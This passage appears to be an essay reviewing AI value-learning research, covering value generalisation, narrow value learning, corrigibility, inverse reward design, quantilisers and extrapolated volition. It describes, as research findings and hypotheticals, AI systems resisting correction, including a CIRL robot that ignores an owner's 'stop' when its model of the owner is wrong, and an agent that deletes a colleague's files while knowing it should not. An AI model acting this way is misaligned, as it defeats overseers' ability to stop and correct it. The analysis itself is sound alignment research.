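The procedure makes this problem worse because it asks about cases where reasonable generalisations disagree. They mostly agree about everyday cases, so the questions tend to be about strange ones, where people have the least experience. Steiner feared that a system might drift into asking people harder and harder questions while treating their answers as strong evidence. He wanted the system to model the people answering, but that requires an error model, which raises Christiano's problem again.

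The commenter agreed that people contradict themselves when they don't have enough time to think, but regarded this as the same problem of carrying judgements over to unusual cases. They also argued that if no human can be trusted to decide what an AI should do, then no human can be trusted to build one either, and the whole effort is hopeless. Steiner replied that if someone copied a careful researcher's mind into a computer, the copy would probably go back to working on alignment. And a system that has learned to reproduce someone's decisions, as an image classifier reproduces labels, might lack the abilities that made the person worth trusting.

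### Where the missing information comes from

Steiner's more general objection is that data alone never determine how to generalise beyond them. Suppose there are 1,000 possible yes-or-no moral questions and a system has seen the answers to 990. The last ten have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers, all consistent with the 990 it has seen. Averaged over all 1,024, any set of guesses gets five right, which is no better than tossing a coin. Results like this are called "no free lunch" theorems. A learner does better than chance only if it makes some assumption, such as that similar questions have similar answers, and that assumption is true.

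Steiner illustrates this with *dropout*, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a neural network. Image classifiers trained with dropout generalise better because it favours smooth boundaries between categories, and the boundaries people care about are usually smooth. Researchers who use it are building in knowledge they already had about the world. For values, a system has to pick one generalisation of human behaviour and use it to make plans. He thinks people will have to do hard, complicated work to provide the information for that choice.

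The commenter answered that a system could get the information from what it learned on other tasks, which researchers call *transfer learning*. Children generalise from far fewer examples than machines need, so better learning is clearly possible. The commenter expected researchers to achieve it before they build an AI that matches people on all tasks.

Transfer can help a great deal if the other tasks resemble the new one in the right ways. A system that has learned arithmetic in several number bases should be able to handle 33 in binary. But it's less clear which tasks would teach a system to extend moral lessons as people do. Sotala discusses a worry that people draw similar conclusions from praise and blame partly because they share a genetic design. Children may learn to share so readily because evolution disposed them to return favours, and an AI given the same feedback might form a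 different concept.

Language models weaken that worry because they learn from human writing, which is full of people extending old rules to new cases in court judgments, family arguments and advice columns. This gives the models much more to transfer from than the systems that Steiner and the commenter had in mind. Human writing covers many situations that a given user has never faced, but fewer that no human has faced, and its coverage of those is mostly speculation.

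Designers also can't easily check that the right lessons have carried over. *What does it mean for correct operation to rely on transfer learning* points out that some approaches to alignment depend on transfer more than others. In familiar cases, designers can compare a system's answers with human ones and correct it, but where they have no trustworthy answers, they have to rely on the transfer. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* describes a way to rely on it less, in which people supervise how the model applies its lessons to new cases. The aim is to get the answers a person would give after learning from all the data the model has seen. The post calls the idea "more of a research proposal than an algorithm" because so many serious questions remain open.

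In an exchange on the website Arbital, someone wanted to treat these difficulties as parts of a learning problem and regarded it as an empirical question which of them would prove hard. Yudkowsky (2016) worried about when the evidence would arrive. If simple systems misbehave and optimists expect more predictive power to fix them, the fix could come too late even if the optimists are right.

### Working out some values from others

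People care about far more outcomes than their actions ever reveal, including outcomes they have never thought about, so a system could get every revealed value right and all the others wrong. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) calls this the *value generalisation problem*. Statistics about other people help in some areas, which is how Spotify can recommend a band its user has never heard, but they can't help with an outcome that has no precedent. De Font-Reaulx argues that human values have a structure that supplies much of the missing information.

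Yet people make such predictions all the time. De Font-Reaulx doesn't know Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He infers this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as health. People want many things because of what they lead to, so a system could reason from one value to another, as it already reasons from actions to values.

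His formula for the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

Here r(o) is what the outcome is worth to the person in itself. Each Impact term is the difference that the person expects the outcome to make through one of its consequences. For a consequence x that either happens or doesn't, his definition simplifies to

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)]

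The probabilities are the person's own beliefs.

In one of his examples, a woman called Miriam is deciding whether to have a flu vaccine. Suppose that avoiding flu is worth 100 points more to her than catching it, that she thinks the vaccine raises her chance of avoiding it from 90% to 96%, and that she counts a sore arm as −2. The impact is 100 × 0.06 = 6, so the vaccine is worth 4 points to her and she has it. If she believed she was already immune, the impact would be zero and she wouldn't have it.

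A system can also run the calculation backwards. Suppose it knows everything except how much Miriam dislikes flu. When it sees her have the vaccine, it can infer that the benefit outweighs the sore arm, so avoiding flu must be worth more than 2 / 0.06, or about 33 points, to her. It can then value an option that doesn't exist yet, such as a painless nasal spray. If she would expect the spray to raise her chance of avoiding flu from 90% to 99%, it must be worth at least 3 points to her.

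De Font-Reaulx contrasts this with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which might infer that Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. That inference fits her behaviour but gives no reason to expect that she would want the spray. His model would also have helped with the landowners who hardly missed the airspace above their fields, because it records what they wanted the space for.

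The model needs a lot of information. If Miriam has the vaccine mainly to protect her grandmother, her choice reveals much less about her own dislike of flu, so the system has to know what she believes and which consequences she has in mind. The model also assumes that people arrive at their values by something like an expected value calculation. De Font-Reaulx claims that cognitive neuroscience overwhelmingly supports this. But a brain can compute expected values and still choose badly, so Christiano's doubts about treating people as rational agents still apply.

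His model works best for unprecedented catastrophes. A catastrophe would damage nearly everything people care about, so a system could predict that they would oppose it without knowing exactly how much weight they give to each thing. Ann and Ben, who weigh satisfaction and positive emotion differently, would both oppose it. But they disagree about what matters in itself, and the formula takes r as given, so it doesn't address their disagreement. It also doesn't address the question of Wei Dai's player, who wonders whether creatures in a computer game matter at all.

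De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a system should do about false beliefs. He imagines a person who values smoking only because they wrongly think it does almost no harm. A system that uses the smoker's own probabilities should help them smoke, but one that uses accurate probabilities should not. The formula works with either set, so designers still have to decide when to correct people.

### Judges that already exist

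Language models have learned a good deal about human moral judgement without anyone first solving the theoretical problems. Matthew Barnett argues in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that this should make people more optimistic about alignment. He distinguishes between a system that understands human values, a system that cares about them, and a function that designers can consult to judge how good an outcome is. A system that merely understands human values might lie about them or stay silent. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, generally gave sensible answers to ethical questions, and Barnett judged that these approached the answers of an average human. He expected designers would soon be able to ask such a model about any outcome and use its answers as an adequate "human value function".

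He is criticising Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who he says used to treat building such a function as a hard problem in its own right. By his account, they reply that they never doubted an AI would *understand* human values, and thought the hard part was getting it to care. Soares has written that most of the alignment problem is getting a powerful mind to pursue any chosen goal at all, and that choosing the goal is a much smaller part.

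Barnett accepts that GPT-4 may not care about human values and that this part of the problem remains. But he points out that Bensinger's essay on the subject describes a machine that faithfully pursues a goal its programmers wrote without fully understanding human values. A better description of the goal would help with that. Barnett goes further in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, where he allows that GPT-4 might only predict human morality without caring about it, but finds it more plausible that alignment generalises well, as many other properties of these models do. He also concedes that an easily aligned GPT-4 doesn't guarantee that systems smarter than people will be easy to align.

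Another reply is that ordinary human judgement was never the standard. Barnett rejects this by citing an old essay by Yudkowsky, in which someone wishes for their mother to be far from a burning building and the wish is granted in a way that harms her. Yudkowsky wrote that a long but finite description would cover "all the judgments you would make". Barnett takes this to mean that the task was to capture one ordinary person's judgements. Soares disagreed in the discussion that followed, denying that the difficulty had ever been to work out what to do when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre.

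The participants also disagreed about how surprising GPT-4 should have been. One recalled predicting in late 2021 or early 2022 that language models would find ethical questions no harder than other questions. Another replied that this prediction came after the surprise of GPT-3 in 2020, whereas Barnett was comparing 2023 with what people expected in 2007. Bensinger has said that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted such good language ability so early.

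Barnett's reading of the old essays is reasonable, but Christiano's critique doesn't depend on it, since a function that matches the average person's judgement still copies human judgement. Such a function is also much safer as a check on proposed plans than as a goal to maximise, because an optimiser magnifies small errors in the weights, as it did with Ann and Ben.

The models of 2025 and 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4, which makes it harder to argue that an AI can't learn ordinary moral judgement. They also make the first two steps of the questioning procedure quick. A hospital could ask a model for a hundred interpretations of its committee's past rankings, along with cases that would distinguish between them, and have a useful draft within minutes.

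They also provide better evidence about whether a system that knows what people value will act on it. People had to judge GPT-4 mostly by its answers to questions, but newer models often work as agents that run code and operate other software for long stretches. If such an agent can explain why it shouldn't delete a colleague's files and then deletes them anyway, more knowledge of human values won't fix the problem. Experiments on whether trained values carry over to new settings test for failures like this. It is harder to test whether a model's judgement has become better than ours. A recent model can write a fluent essay on whether Dai's player may switch off the game, but people who can't answer the question themselves will struggle to tell whether the essay is right.

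## The reply that learned preferences should be given a smaller job

Some researchers accept most of the critique. They conclude that if a system can't learn from data about people what to do in cases nobody has faced, designers should build systems that don't need to learn it. Such a system would use learned preferences where they work and leave the larger decisions to people.

### Leaving the ends to people

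Christiano, who made many of the arguments in the critique, also argued for this reply in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. The most ambitious system he describes would learn what its user wants over the very long term. It could keep pursuing the user's goals after the user died, or rebuild the sort of civilisation people would want if humanity disappeared. It might also spend months or years on aims the user would never have chosen, because it had worked out that they served the user better. A narrow system learns, for example, that the user wants an appointment on Tuesday and doesn't want to inconvenience anyone. It may correct the user's mistakes, but only those the user would recognise as such.

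That condition makes the case of the woman who plans to wait for £60 and then takes the £50 much easier to handle, because a narrow system doesn't have to work out which choice expresses what she really wants. It can show her both choices, and if she calls one of them a lapse, it can help her avoid repeating it. If she can't decide, it doesn't intervene.

Christiano himself raises the objection that a clever enough machine could make much better long-term plans than people can, and that people will eventually want those plans. His main answer is that some of the things people want as means are very general, such as staying in control of their AI systems, gaining resources and influence, and understanding the world and their own wishes better. A system could use all its abilities to pursue these without needing to know what the resources were finally for. For example, it could invest a charity's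 endowment very well before the trustees had agreed whether to spend the money on malaria prevention or museums. Christiano also hopes that such systems could help people deliberate and plan better than they do alone.

Christiano admits that the system would still need a sound concept of "meaningful control". He thinks this is easier to learn than a full account of human values, because it doesn't require settling questions on which people's intuitions conflict, and because the system can keep asking questions as circumstances change. But if the charity's money grew through trades that no trustee could understand, the trustees might have only formal control. Christiano has described a similar choice about an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics nobody understands. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse whatever they don't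 understand and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do for them.

Shah reached a similar position by questioning the argument that ambitious value learning is necessary. According to that argument, people can't exploit a system much cleverer than they are, a system that nobody can exploit must act as if it maximises expected utility, and designers must get the utility function right because small errors in it can be catastrophic. Shah thinks the step about expected utility is uninformative, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. Someone who described a calculator as pursuing the goal of giving correct answers would wrongly predict that it will still add 5 and 3 after being hit with a hammer.

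Shah still expects people to build systems that pursue goals, and he thinks that a system whose internal reasoning maximised a simple utility function would be dangerous. But if the danger comes from what people choose to build, they can build something else. He suggests systems that accept correction or follow norms, and collections of specialised services that keep one another in check. He also thinks that any system meant to produce good outcomes over the long term will need people to keep giving it information.

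A narrow system can still outdo its teachers at a task if they judge its results instead of demonstrating the work. As Shah notes in *What is narrow value learning?*, it can also do jobs people would rather avoid, such as handling hot objects. The narrow approach mainly gives up on building a system that knows better than people what is worth wanting.

### Accepting correction

A system that leaves the choice of goals to people has to stop when they tell it to. Researchers call this willingness to accept correction *corrigibility*, and uncertainty about what people want can make a system partly corrigible. Suppose a gardening robot about to trim a hedge estimates a 70% chance that trimming is worth 10 points to the owner, and a 30% chance that it is worth −20 because the hedge hides a nest the owner would want to protect. The expected value of trimming is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, so the robot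 gets ready to start.

Then the owner shouts "stop". If owners shout this 95% of the time when there is a nest and 5% of the time when there isn't, the probability of a nest rises to 0.89. The expected value of trimming falls to about −17, so the robot stops.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed that a programmer's error can remove this incentive. If the programmers left nests out of the things an owner might care about, no amount of shouting can convince the robot that the owner is trying to protect one. The robot concludes that the owner has made a mistake and carries on trimming. The incentive depends on the system's idea of what people want, so it is least reliable when that idea is wrong, which is when people most need to stop the system.

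Designers could instead try to train corrigibility directly, but they would need to know what they were training. Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, pointed out that nobody had solved even the subproblem of making an AI's answers informative or accurate. Christiano agreed in the comments that nobody had yet clearly defined a useful concept of corrigibility, if one existed, and that researchers had no training method they believed would ensure it.

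### Norms suited to a role

A system can stop on command and still do its job badly. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the standard for doing it well should come from the system's role rather than the preferences of the person it serves.

Their argument starts with an assumption built into any reward function, that people can always trade one value against another. In narrow decisions they usually can, as when a shopper weighs the quality of groceries against the price. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't object to learned reward functions for such decisions, provided the system using them has a limited scope. But some choices in a person's life may involve options the person can't rank at all.

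People's preferences also change. If someone changes their mind because they learned a fact, a system can aim at what they would want if they were better informed. That approach doesn't help when someone adapts to oppressive surroundings, or practises an art in order to appreciate it more. Neither set of preferences is better informed than the other, so a system told to satisfy "the user's preferences" can't tell which to satisfy. It may even have an incentive to shift the user towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

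Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a general-purpose system should try to be a good assistant. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, and is wary of applying preferences from one part of their life to another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options and doesn't pretend to know which is better. Suppose a user asks whether to leave a well-paid job to become a teacher. A system that maximises a learned score will recommend the change if teaching scores 50.1 and the present job 50.0. A good assistant would find out what local teachers earn and what would happen to the user's pension, then leave the decision to the user.

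They think that developers already train systems towards such standards but call this alignment with preferences. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, the form of preference learning widely used to train language models, the people who compare a model's answers mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, not which answer would most improve their own lives. Their choices are therefore evidence about what makes a good answer from an assistant, and there is little reason to expect a reward model trained on them to work far outside that setting.

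The standards of a role can be higher than what the people in it now achieve. Medicine requires accurate diagnosis, and every doctor sometimes gets a diagnosis wrong, so a system that diagnosed accurately more often would be better than doctors by their own standard. Role norms are less useful where experts disagree about what good work is. A city planner's role, for example, doesn't determine how much traffic to accept in exchange for quiet streets. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards. Negotiation would give the planner's system an answer, but it wouldn't show that the answer was right.

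Shah is drawn to norms partly because many of them are prohibitions. He expects ordinary AI research to keep getting better at teaching systems what to do, and thinks catastrophes come from systems that don't know what not to do. Children learn not to litter or take other people's things, which suggests norms are easier to learn than a full account of human values. A system might infer some norms from the state of a house, since a clean carpet suggests that nobody should cross it in muddy shoes.

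But people developed these norms for creatures with human abilities. A commenter asked Shah to imagine a norm that lets everyone say what they like and encourages them to be interesting. Among humans this is harmless, because there is a limit to how interesting a person can be. A far more capable system could obey the same norm by producing words that people couldn't stop listening to. Shah agreed that this was a potential problem, and grouped it with the worry that powerful AI would change technology so fast that the norms would have to change quickly too.

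Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, wants AI systems to follow a society's shared norms as those norms develop, and considers fixed documents such as constitutions insufficient. This works if the society changes its norms in time. The Supreme Court upheld public use of the airways in 1946, more than forty years after the first powered flight. Aircraft did not have to be designed to wait for that ruling, but an AI system designed to follow shared norms would have to wait for them to change.

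### Treating a written goal as evidence

Designers can also make a system interpret its instructions cautiously. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward function as evidence about what its designer wants, interpreted in light of the settings the designer had in mind.

In their example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She tests it on maps of grass and dirt, and never thinks about lava. Her reward function therefore has no penalty for lava, and a robot that takes it literally drives straight through lava.

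The method assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that produce good behaviour in the training world:

P(written | true, M) ∝ exp(β × V)

M is the training world, "written" is the reward function Alice wrote, and "true" is one candidate for what she really wants. V is the average true reward a robot would collect in M if it followed the reward function she wrote. β measures how good a designer she is, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The system divides by the total over every reward function she might have written to get probabilities, then applies Bayes' rule to weigh the candidates, as in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning.

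Suppose Alice could write only two reward functions, one that sends the robot round three squares of grass and one that sends it across them. Going round scores 0 whether or not she likes grass. Crossing scores −3 if she dislikes grass and +3 if she likes it. With β = 1, she writes the "go round" version 95% of the time if she dislikes grass and 5% of the time if she likes it. If the robot first thought these two tastes equally likely, seeing the "go round" version makes it 95% sure that she dislikes grass.

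Lava might be worth −10, 0 or +10 a square to her. The training maps contain no lava, so V is the same in all three cases and her reward function provides no evidence about which is right. If the robot assigned the three values equal probability before seeing her reward function, it still does afterwards.

A robot that averages over this uncertainty can still cross the lava. Suppose a short cut across two squares of lava saves four points of travel. The average value of lava is zero, so the short cut looks four points better than the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot draw a sample of candidate reward functions and choose the route that does best under the worst of them. In the worst case the lava loses the robot 20 points, so it takes the detour.

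They tested this in a simulated grid called Lavaland and counted how many runs touched lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In one version, lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to another. The two sensors had always agreed in training, so the robot couldn't tell which one mattered. It therefore headed for a target where they still agreed. In harder versions, the robot had no lava detector and instead received 50 numbers describing each square.

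The cautious robots avoided lava much better than robots that took the written reward literally, though the paper shows the rates only in a chart. All of them did worse when the designer's reward depended on a classifier that could label a square only as dirt, grass or target, and that sometimes labelled lava as the target.

This error model is easier to defend than most because it assumes that Alice's reward function is reliable where she tested it and may be wrong elsewhere. But if she is wrong about grass, the robot will usually be wrong too. In new territory, the robot also avoids good things along with bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it would avoid a giant pot of gold, and that the method can't be expected to work well unless the candidates include something close to the true reward function.

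*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) starts from a similar picture, in which the designer's true reward function is too complex to write down exactly and the agent optimises a proxy. It assumes that, once the true reward is fixed, the proxy doesn't depend on the environment the agent faces. In Alice's case, this would mean that the presence of lava didn't affect what she wrote. Simply optimising such a proxy doesn't reveal which parts of it to doubt, whereas inverse reward design uses the training world to find them.

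#### Asking about the pot of gold

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the robot to need to ask the designer further questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) keeps their assumption about how designers choose reward functions and combines it with active learning. Alice can easily say whether she wants gold, but asking helps less with the hospital committee's new organ or the creatures in Wei Dai's computer game, because people may have no good answer.

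Even when people can answer, there may be too many questions. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues) describes a formal version of asking only when the candidate hypotheses disagree, called "knows what it knows" learning. Under certain conditions, it asks a limited number of questions and makes no critical errors. As in the hospital example, a correct hypothesis has to be on the list, and efficient versions exist only for simple kinds of hypothesis. A variant relaxes the need for a correct hypothesis, but the number of questions can then grow exponentially with the number of features. If it doubled with each feature, thirty features would take about a billion questions.

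When nobody can answer, a cautious system can do what it would have done without the new option. The committee's system could keep ranking patients for ordinary kidneys and leave the new organ unused. This is safe only if delay is safe, and patients on the list may die in the meantime.

### Choosing at random from the best one per cent

Another kind of restraint limits how hard a system searches for a high score. The simplest version has it stop at "good enough", but Taylor and colleagues explain why this can fail. If a system is told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% certainty, the first plan it generates might be to make as many as physically possible. That plan meets the target, so the system stops searching and carries it out.

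A *quantiliser*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the plans that experienced city planners would draw up. It ranks these actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. In *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, Shah treats the quantiliser as the main example of a design that tolerates a slightly wrong utility function.

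The tolerance has a precise limit. Let p(a) be the probability of an action a in the trusted distribution, and h(a) the harm it would do, which is never less than zero. The quantiliser picks each action in the top fraction with probability p(a) / q and never picks the others. So

expected harm = Σ (over the top actions) [p(a) / q] × h(a) ≤ (1 / q) × Σ (over all actions) p(a) × h(a)

The sum on the right is the expected harm from the trusted distribution. The inequality holds because the remaining actions can only add harm. With q = 0.01, a quantiliser is therefore at most 100 times as harmful, on average, as the planners. If one in a million of the planners' plans would end in disaster, at most one in 10,000 of the quantiliser's would.

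The limit holds even if nobody has thought of the disaster and every disastrous plan scores highly. It doesn't require an account of what the planners value or where they go wrong, which is an advantage because Christiano thinks such an account would be hard to write. A system that always took the top-scoring plan would lack this protection, because that plan might be disastrous.

The choice of q sets how much risk people accept for a better score. If the scores of the planners' plans follow a bell curve, the trade looks like this:

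| q | Limit on expected harm, compared with the planners | Average score of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 times | 1.8 standard deviations above the planners' average |
| 0.01 | 100 times | 2.7 standard deviations above |
| 0.001 | 1,000 times | 3.4 standard deviations above |

So a quantiliser can score much higher than a typical expert, like a very good planner who always performs well. But it will almost never choose something that experts would almost never propose. For example, a quantiliser based on human Go players would have been very unlikely to play Move 37.

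Taylor and colleagues see the choice of trusted distribution as the main difficulty. A random action from it has to be safe, and a random action from its top 1% has to be good enough to do the job. For a hard problem such as curing a disease, the top 1% of ordinary research plans may all fail. If 2% of the original plans are disastrous, the upper limit on the chance of disaster at q = 0.01 is 200%, which gives no protection. This is most likely in unfamiliar situations, where even experienced people may start with bad plans.

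Competition is a particular threat to this design because anyone can raise the score by lowering q. A property developer that lowered q from 0.01 to 0.001 would get higher-scoring plans straight away, and might see no harm from the extra risk for years. Shah's premise that people will abandon safe methods for stronger ones seems especially plausible here. Christiano replies that a system pursuing resources on its user's behalf need not be at a significant disadvantage, but he has in mind a system that uses all its ingenuity, which a quantiliser is designed not to do.

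### When familiar features come apart

Armstrong wants a system to extend its values to new situations, but first to identify the different ways it could do so. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he calls it *model splintering* when the features or concepts behind a goal break down. *Concept extrapolation* means extending the goal to situations where this has happened.

His example is a system that learns from pictures of people. The smiling people have the word "happy" written on their pictures, and the others have "sad". As long as the face and the word always match, the system has no need to distinguish them. Then it learns to change the writing, and it can produce a miserable face labelled "happy". Armstrong wants the system to respond in three steps:

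1. Notice that features which used to go together have come apart.
2. List the goals that its original training could support, such as real smiles or the word "happy".
3. Choose between these goals, with help from people if necessary, or find an action that does reasonably well by all of them.

The list could be endless. Armstrong's group studied pictures of two handwritten digits, one above the other, with both always zero or both always one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But a program could classify the pictures by the upper left curve of one zero, or by hundreds of other details. Armstrong's solution is to look at new, unlabelled pictures. If many of them show a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between top and bottom. If the left and right halves of the digits start to vary separately, the system should consider that distinction instead.

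Armstrong said his group had published a benchmark based on the happy and sad faces, and that standard training methods could handle the task. He hoped to extend the work to agents that act, such as those trained on a simple platform game called CoinRun. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When researchers moved it, the agents ignored it and kept running right.

Once it has a list, the system could combine the candidate goals cautiously. One method Armstrong mentions is to add their logarithms, which gives each goal diminishing returns. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the system that put all 100 units of effort into satisfaction would instead put 51 into satisfaction and 49 into positive emotion. Ann then rates the result 50.4 and Ben rates it 49.6, so neither gets the outcome they would hate.

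The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, objected that some candidates are exact opposites. He imagined someone who wants a high bank balance. Their past behaviour also fits wanting a high balance until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and a low one after that. Beyond that point, no compromise between the two goals is possible. Armstrong replied that there should be some evidence of such a strange reversal in what the person says or does, and that a system should ignore the possibility without it. He also described the cautious combination as a placeholder.

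His reply works for bank balances, because we already know that the length of a blockchain has nothing to do with why anyone wants money. It is harder to apply when people don't know whether a new feature matters. If someone offers them a copy of their mind that behaves identically but may not be conscious, they can't dismiss the possible lack of consciousness as irrelevant, and their past behaviour won't reveal how much weight to give it.

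Even a system designed for restraint may depend on extending a concept correctly. Armstrong regards corrigibility as an extension of the idea of a well-intentioned assistant, which people know only from human examples. A human assistant can't draft ten thousand contracts overnight, so nobody has had to decide whether a good assistant would wait for a signature on each one. A designer who gives learned preferences a smaller job still has to settle what "assistant" and "control" mean for a system that can work at that speed.

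Armstrong thinks experience will have to show which methods work, and he doesn't claim that theory guarantees success. He is encouraged by cases where people have extended a value well. One of his favourites is the route from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. The people who wrote those words in 1776 didn't mean them that way, and if a cautious system had stopped to ask them, most would probably have said that women should not vote.

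## The reply that the target is what people would judge after reflection

The men of 1776 might have judged votes for women differently if they had known more and argued for longer. Some researchers think an AI system should aim at what people would judge after this kind of reflection, and should treat what people say today only as evidence of that judgement.

This gives "better than expert" a definite meaning. Suppose the hospital committee would settle on a particular ranking for its new organ after a year of studying every relevant fact and argument. That ranking is the standard, and a system does better than the committee if its ranking is closer to the standard than the one the committee would normally produce.

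The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach *indirect normativity*. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance as whatever a rational agent would value in ideal conditions. Moral philosophy has older, related ideas. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* mentions Rawls and Goodman's "reflective equilibrium", in which a person adjusts their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together. It also mentions Harsanyi and Railton's "ideal advisor" theories, which hold roughly that what is good for you is what a fully informed version of you would advise.

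### Extrapolating what people want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) describes a man called Fred who has to choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it's in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for A but his *volition* is for B, because he would ask for B if he knew where the diamond was.

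To extrapolate someone's volition is to work out what they would want if certain things about them were different. Yudkowsky wants to know what people would want if they:

- *knew more*, as in Fred's case;
- *thought faster*, which he stretches to include thinking better, so that someone with an elaborate scheme for reaching a banana would spot the simple one;
- *were more the people they wished they were*. Fred wants to kill Steve and says it's because Steve hurts others, but really Fred hates him. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to outgrow his own. Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition;
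- *had grown up farther together*, since people form their views by living with others and not alone in a padded cell.

The system would do this for everyone and act where the results agree, or "cohere". Agreement would depend on how strong and clear a wish is, as well as how many people hold it. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a mild and confused one held by 60%.

Yudkowsky suggests three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. *Muddle* is how far it contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one but complain if not. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today. If the hospital committee overlooked a test result, the correction is at short distance, because the members would accept it at once. A ranking for the new organ might be at medium distance,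 where the members would need a lot of education and argument before it seemed obvious. At long distance, they wouldn't understand the answer.

Christiano's narrow assistant stays at short distance, since it corrects only the mistakes its user would recognise. Yudkowsky thinks that people helping their friends should also stay at short distance, because we extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering for other people's own good. He would let a well-built AI go further, but with more power to prevent things than to bring them about. For example, if our distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp, that is a decent reason to stop anyone from destroying all the cheesecake, but a poor reason to fill our lives with it. Later in the essay he becomes less sure that this rule belongs in the starting procedure, because it might make it too hard for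 people to replace the procedure with a better one. He wants them to be able to replace it, since he intends extrapolated volition mainly as a way of asking people what should come next.

Reflection might not make people kinder. Yudkowsky admits that if 80% of humanity turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. He still thinks the programmers shouldn't adjust the result to suit themselves, though they may refuse to run the system. He also considers appointing a "Last Judge" to approve or reject the predicted outcome, but notes that an American of 1800 shown the America of 2000 might well have been horrified, and that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A judge's horror could therefore mean that the extrapolation had failed or that it had worked, which is an example of the general problem of recognising a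 better judge.

### A definition that nobody has to compute

"What we would want if we knew more" is still vague. Christiano (2012) tried to make it precise in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. He believed his version was the first exact statement of a goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if a system pursued it without restrictions, though he didn't think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

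*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarises the proposal in two steps. The designer makes a mathematical model of one human brain, then specifies an environment in which that brain would spend centuries thinking about what is good. The system's utility function is whatever the brain comes up with. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* similarly defines the utility of a possible world as how good the speaker would judge it after an idealised process of reflection.

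No computer could run such a process, but a definition can be useful even if nobody can compute the result. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares it to the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰. Nobody will ever count them, but a standard theorem shows that roughly one number in 9 × 10²⁹ in that range is prime. Similarly, a system might be unable to predict the brain's final verdict and still be confident that the verdict wouldn't favour turning the solar system into paperclips. Christiano later acknowledged the worry that an AI might be able to acquire power before it could reason well about such an abstract definition.

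The definition also avoids much of the easy goal inference problem. An ordinary value learner has to sort everything in Christiano's lookup table into values and mistakes, but a system using this definition needs only the entry for what the person concludes at the end of those centuries.

That entry has to be trustworthy, though, and centuries in an artificial environment might twist someone's mind. Critics of indirect normativity have argued that if we can describe from outside how the process could fail, its output can't be the *definition* of what we value, because we must already be using some other standard to call the output a failure. A defender could answer that this standard is also a human judgement, which the designer can take into account when choosing the environment, but the designer has to make that choice before anyone has done the reflecting.

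The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a different difficulty for people who say that the truth in ethics is whatever they would think on reflection. He doubts that an inquiry is of the normal kind if its own endpoint makes its conclusions true. A person in Christiano's imagined environment who asks whether animals matter can't make progress on the question by answering "they matter if I end up thinking so". Yudkowsky noticed a similar problem, and wanted people to keep inventing their own philosophies instead of consulting their extrapolated volitions.

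Arbital answers by comparing moral judgement to counting. People can miscount, but a fixed rule determines how many apples are on a table, and taking a pill that makes you see seven doesn't change the number. On this account, "right" refers to the result of a much more complicated function, which starts from a person's present values and the arguments that could properly change them. A pill that made you want to kill people wouldn't make killing right, because the word would still refer to the function you started with. Someone who reflects is therefore attempting a calculation and can get it wrong. For the comparison to hold, the calculation must have one answer, as a count of apples does.

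### Learning how people want to reflect

Dai's version starts from the person's own wishes about how to reflect. He had objected that different experiences turn someone into a different person with different values, so a system needs some way of choosing which experiences to learn from. In the comments under *What is ambitious value learning?*, he proposed two stages:

1. Learn from the person as they are now how they want to live *until* they have worked out their values. They might want a safe place to think and talk to other people, with the AI's help but without any strong pressure from it.
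2. Predict a range of future lives that fit this description, and learn the person's full values only from those lives.

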